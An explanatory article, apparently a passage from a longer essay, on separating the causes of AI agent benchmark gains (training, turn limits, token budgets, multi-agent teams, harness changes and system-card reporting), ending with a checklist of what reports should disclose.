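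Replay is still useful for restoring a state. *ReplayRCA* (2026) repeats the recorded actions in a deterministic sandbox, replaces one action, and then lets the same agent continue live. It compares the outcome with a "placebo" in which the agent's original action goes through the same procedure. The evaluator doesn't have to run the agent again for the early steps, but still has to run it for the rest of the episode.

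### Training that pays off only with enough turns

Reinforcement learning trains an agent by rewarding the episodes that succeed. *What Does Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning Really Improve in LLM Agents?* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2026) compares Qwen models before and after this training under four different turn limits, each stated in the prompt. The table shows how many points the 4-billion-parameter model gained from training with the GRPO algorithm. A task counts as solved if at least one of eight attempts succeeds.

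| Tasks | 25% of the full limit | 50% | 75% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrozenLake (crossing a grid) | −1.6 | +6.0 | +9.4 | +10.8 |
| DeepCoder-MT (programming) | −4.8 | +4.5 | +8.7 | +10.7 |
| BFCL (tool calls) | −0.5 | +2.0 | +5.8 | +3.8 |
| InterCode-SQL (database queries) | 0.0 | +3.4 | +5.6 | +12.5 |

At the smallest turn limit, training brought no gain on any of the four sets, and the model with 8 billion parameters did worse on all four after training. Some FrozenLake and BFCL tasks are impossible in so few turns, but that can't explain the results for programming and database queries, where a single correct submission is enough.

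On the programming tasks, the untrained model scored 34.0% at the smallest limit and 48.3% at the full limit, while the trained model scored 29.2% and 59.0%. A developer who compared the untrained model at the smallest limit with the trained model at the full limit would report a gain of 25 points. Averaged over the two orders in which the changes can be made, training accounts for about 3 of those points and the larger limit for about 22.

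Zhu, Jin and colleagues put the original and trained models in the same situations and scored their next actions to find out what training had changed. The trained model chose the better action in only 46.8% of programming situations and 42.8% of FrozenLake situations, but in 67.3% and 65.7% when the researchers introduced an error first. The training seems mainly to have taught the model to recover from mistakes, which takes extra turns.

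Two other training algorithms did beat the untrained model on FrozenLake at the smallest limit. Zhu, Jin and colleagues also largely removed the weakness by varying the turn limit during training. With GRPO, this raised the 4-billion-parameter model's programming score at the smallest limit from 29.2% to 38.1%, above the untrained model's 34.0%, and slightly raised its score at the full limit. The gain had therefore been missing because the model was trained only with a generous limit, not because of reinforcement learning itself.

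### A better method or more attempts

Many proposed improvements to agents work by running them several times, which changes the token budget as well as the method. *What Moves the Pareto Frontier in Tool-Using Agents?* (Simhadri, 2026) compares an ordinary ReAct agent with four such variants, all using Gemini 2.5 Flash. The first revises its answer once without new tool calls, the second takes a vote over three attempts, and the third has the model combine three attempts into one answer. The fourth, Reflexion, makes up to seven attempts, with a critique after each. The paper reports accuracy and average tokens per task for each agent.

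| Method | HotpotQA | FEVER | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReAct | 38.3%, 9,162 | 62.2%, 3,508 | 75.7%, 3,720 |
| One revision | 39.2%, 12,399 | 63.7%, 5,996 | 85.9%, 4,752 |
| Vote over three | 44.4%, 27,846 | 63.3%, 10,752 | 79.2%, 11,434 |
| Three combined | 42.8%, 35,398 | 66.7%, 15,037 | 87.7%, 13,945 |
| Reflexion | 46.0%, 46,567 | 78.4%, 18,715 | 84.7%, 5,676 |

On HotpotQA, Reflexion beat ReAct by 7.7 points but used five times as many tokens. The vote, which mostly repeats ReAct, beat it by 6.1 points with far fewer tokens than Reflexion. The 1.6-point difference between the two is well within the variation between runs, so there is little evidence that Reflexion's critiques helped.

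Reflexion's 16-point gain on FEVER is less impressive than it looks because the harness checked each attempt against the answer key and stopped at the first correct one. FEVER has only three possible answers, so an agent with seven attempts could find the right one by elimination. Simhadri warns that accuracy and cost would differ in deployment, where there is no answer key.

A revision on GSM8K adds 10.2 points for about 1,000 tokens, the most points per token in the table. These mathematics problems involve little tool use, so revising the reasoning takes far fewer tokens than a second round of searches.

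Simhadri didn't run any of the agents under a token limit. Simhadri drew the study's budget curves by sorting each method's finished tasks from fewest tokens used to most, an order nobody could know in advance. To separate the effect of the method from the effect of the token budget, an evaluator would have to give every method the same number of tokens and no access to the answers.

Even then, one agent may use the same number of tokens better than another. In *How Do AI Agents Waste Your Money?*, Zeng, Lu and colleagues (2026) removed 41–46% of Kimi-K3's reasoning while it worked on two benchmarks, and the model largely maintained its performance. Some of the tokens that look like extra thinking are repetition.

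### One agent or several

The same problem arises when a system divides a task among several agents. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu et al., 2025) compared a single agent with four kinds of team on six benchmarks, using nine models. It tested nearly every combination, 260 in all, with the same tools, prompts and maximum total number of iterations.

The results depended heavily on the task. On financial analysis, where agents could research different sources in parallel, a team with a central coordinator raised the average score from 34.9% to 63.1%. On planning tasks in the game Minecraft, every kind of team did worse than the single agent, and a team whose agents did not communicate lowered the score from 56.8% to 17.0%. The paper's summary gives these as relative changes of +80.8% and −70.0%, which correspond to +28.2 and −39.8 percentage points.

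Kim and colleagues also propose a rule that using a team stops helping once a single agent solves more than about 45% of the tasks. Yang and Shi (2026) report in *Does Multi-Agent Collaboration Pay When Agents Serve Users?* that, despite equal limits, the single agents in Kim and colleagues' study averaged 7.2 turns and the coordinated teams 27.7. Some of the teams' gains may therefore come from doing more work.

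Yang and Shi tested the rule on τ²-bench, enforcing a limit on the total tokens a team could write in an episode. Each team had a coordinator that spoke to the customer, an agent that used the database, and an adviser on company policy. The limit was four times the number of tokens that was enough for the single agent in three-quarters of its episodes. The team still scored lower than the single agent in 12 of 13 combinations of model and task domain, and tied in the other. Across the 12 combinations in the main analysis, it scored 28 points lower on average, with a 95% interval from 12 to 44.

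Part of this deficit comes from how the team received its tools. The coordinator couldn't see the tool definitions, and only a quarter of its orders to change the database went through exactly as written. Yang and Shi found a partial fix but didn't repeat the main experiment with it. Their results are strong evidence against this team, but weaker evidence against teams in general. The simulated customer mattered too, since changing the model that played it turned the one tie into a 10-point lead for the team.

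They also point out a statistical trap in any claim that weak agents gain the most. If a single agent happens to do well by luck, its baseline rises and the measured gain from adding a team falls by the same amount. Plotting gains against baselines therefore tends to show a downward slope even when no real one exists. If β is the true slope and λ is the share of the variation in baseline scores that reflects real ability, the expected slope is approximately

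λβ − (1 − λ)

With β = 0 and λ = 0.9, the plot would show a slope of −0.1. To avoid this, Yang and Shi measured each model's ability on the other task domains. The resulting slope was −0.41, with an interval from −1.51 to 0.68, so they couldn't tell whether weaker agents gain more.

### How developers publish their scores

Outsiders can rarely separate causes this way from published scores, because the necessary combinations of model and scaffold are missing. Kapoor and colleagues found that few benchmarks had results for several models in one scaffold, and they found no earlier results for any of their 12 model settings on AssistantBench, a set of web tasks. Their own leaderboard is also partial, covering nine models on nine benchmarks with a second scaffold on only some of the benchmarks. More reasoning effort lowered accuracy in most of their comparisons, so a larger budget can't be assumed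 to help. They also discarded one scaffold's results because the logs revealed a data leak, whose effect on the scores could otherwise have been mistaken for the benefit of a better scaffold.

Companies publish many of the best-known scores in system cards, the documents that accompany a new model. According to a summary by jc-aiwiki, the main results in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8 use the maximum reasoning effort and a context of up to a million tokens, and are averaged over five trials. The scores for rival models come from their developers' publications or from leaderboards, so a row in the card's table can mix results from several harnesses.

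Opus 4.8 scored 74.6% on Terminal-Bench 2.1, a set of command-line tasks, in one model card and 82.7% in the card for Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, published twelve days later. R&D World (2026), which compiled the figures, attributes this 8.1-point gain for the same model to changes in the harness. OpenAI had reported 83.4% for GPT-5.5 in its own harness, Codex CLI. GPT-5.5 scored about 81% to 83% in the harness that Anthropic used for its models, and R&D World's *Agentic coding benchmark* (2026) concludes that GPT-5.5's lead over the Claude models narrows or reverses.

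A reported score may also come partly from a model other than the one named. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 have the same weights, but Fable 5 scored 84.3% on this benchmark and Mythos 5 scored 88.0%. In 20.9% of the trials, Fable 5's safety system stopped the model from continuing, and Opus 4.8 took over.

Small errors in these descriptions can mislead readers about the budget. Six days after publishing the Opus 4.8 card, Anthropic corrected "a 1M token limit" in one evaluation to "an unlimited token budget". It also corrected its *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5 and Mythos 5, changing the effort level behind the best result on Vending-Bench, a simulated business, from maximum to high. Anyone who had relied on the original versions to match budgets with a rival would have used the wrong budget.

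A change of metric can also look like a gain. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026) describes a score on GDP.pdf, a set of 100 tasks with real documents, rising from 29.8% to 72.7% with an internal harness and 87.6% with Python tools. But a reader's summary of the *System Card* lists the 29.8% as a strict pass rate and the 87.6% as the average share of criteria met. A system that meets each of ten independent criteria 90% of the time would meet 90% of the criteria on average, but would meet all ten in only about 35% (0.9¹⁰) of its attempts. The tools may have helped, but these two figures can't show by how much.

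Some results are easier to interpret because they come with details about the agent setup, time budget or cost. Anthropic's card for Opus 4.6 gives separate BrowseComp scores for a single agent (83.73%) and a team (86.57%). Opus 5 has results at more than one time budget on two tests of software exploitation. According to Mowshowitz's *Claude Opus 5* (2026), the model is close to Mythos 5 with two hours but falls behind with six. Outside evaluators often publish costs as well. On Vals AI's *Terminal-Bench 2.0* (2026) leaderboard, GPT-5.5 leads Opus 4.8 by 3.2 points in the same harness, but costs about twice as much per test and takes almost five times as long.

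Comparing costs can sometimes rule out higher spending as the cause of a gain. *Claude Debuts Another Opus* (2026) reports that Opus 5 scored 30.2% on the game benchmark ARC-AGI-3 in a run that cost $20,700, while GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8% for $25,100. Higher spending can't explain that lead, but it might explain part of a more recent one. O'Shei (2026) notes in *Fable 5.2 tops the benchmark but runs at batch speed* that Claude Fable 5.2, which topped a combined index of nine evaluations in November 2026, wrote almost four times as many tokens as the median model.

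### Do buyers need the breakdown?

One objection to separating these causes is that customers don't need to know how much each contributed. In the invented example, a customer who buys the new system gets 60%, whatever the cause. The model's 4.3-point contribution isn't sold separately, and developers may design a model, its tools and its limits to work together.

This objection is reasonable against using Shapley shares as a buying guide, but much less convincing against publishing the table of combinations, because few buyers start from the company's old system. Someone who already uses the old model with a search tool and 60 steps would gain 6 points by upgrading the model, and someone who has no search tool and whose budget allows only 20 steps would gain 3. A third customer might keep the old model, add the tool and the steps, and get 54% at a lower price. The headline gain of 20 points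 applies only to customers who would change everything at once.

The breakdown matters even more to people who track progress in AI. If they credit all 20 points to the model, they will expect a similar gain from the next model, even though most of this gain came from a tool and a limit that the company can add only once.

### What a report needs to include

To let readers separate the causes of a gain, a report should give:

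- the exact version of every model, its reasoning setting, and any fallback or helper models;
- the tasks, any exclusions, and the result for each task;
- the grading rule, and whether the agent received feedback from it;
- the tools, what information they could reach, and any simulated user;
- the version of the harness, with its prompts and call format;
- every limit, whether the agent knew about it, and how many episodes reached it;
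- the tokens, time and money that each system actually used;
- the number of runs and how much the scores varied between them;
- the old model's score under the new conditions, and the new model's score under the old ones.
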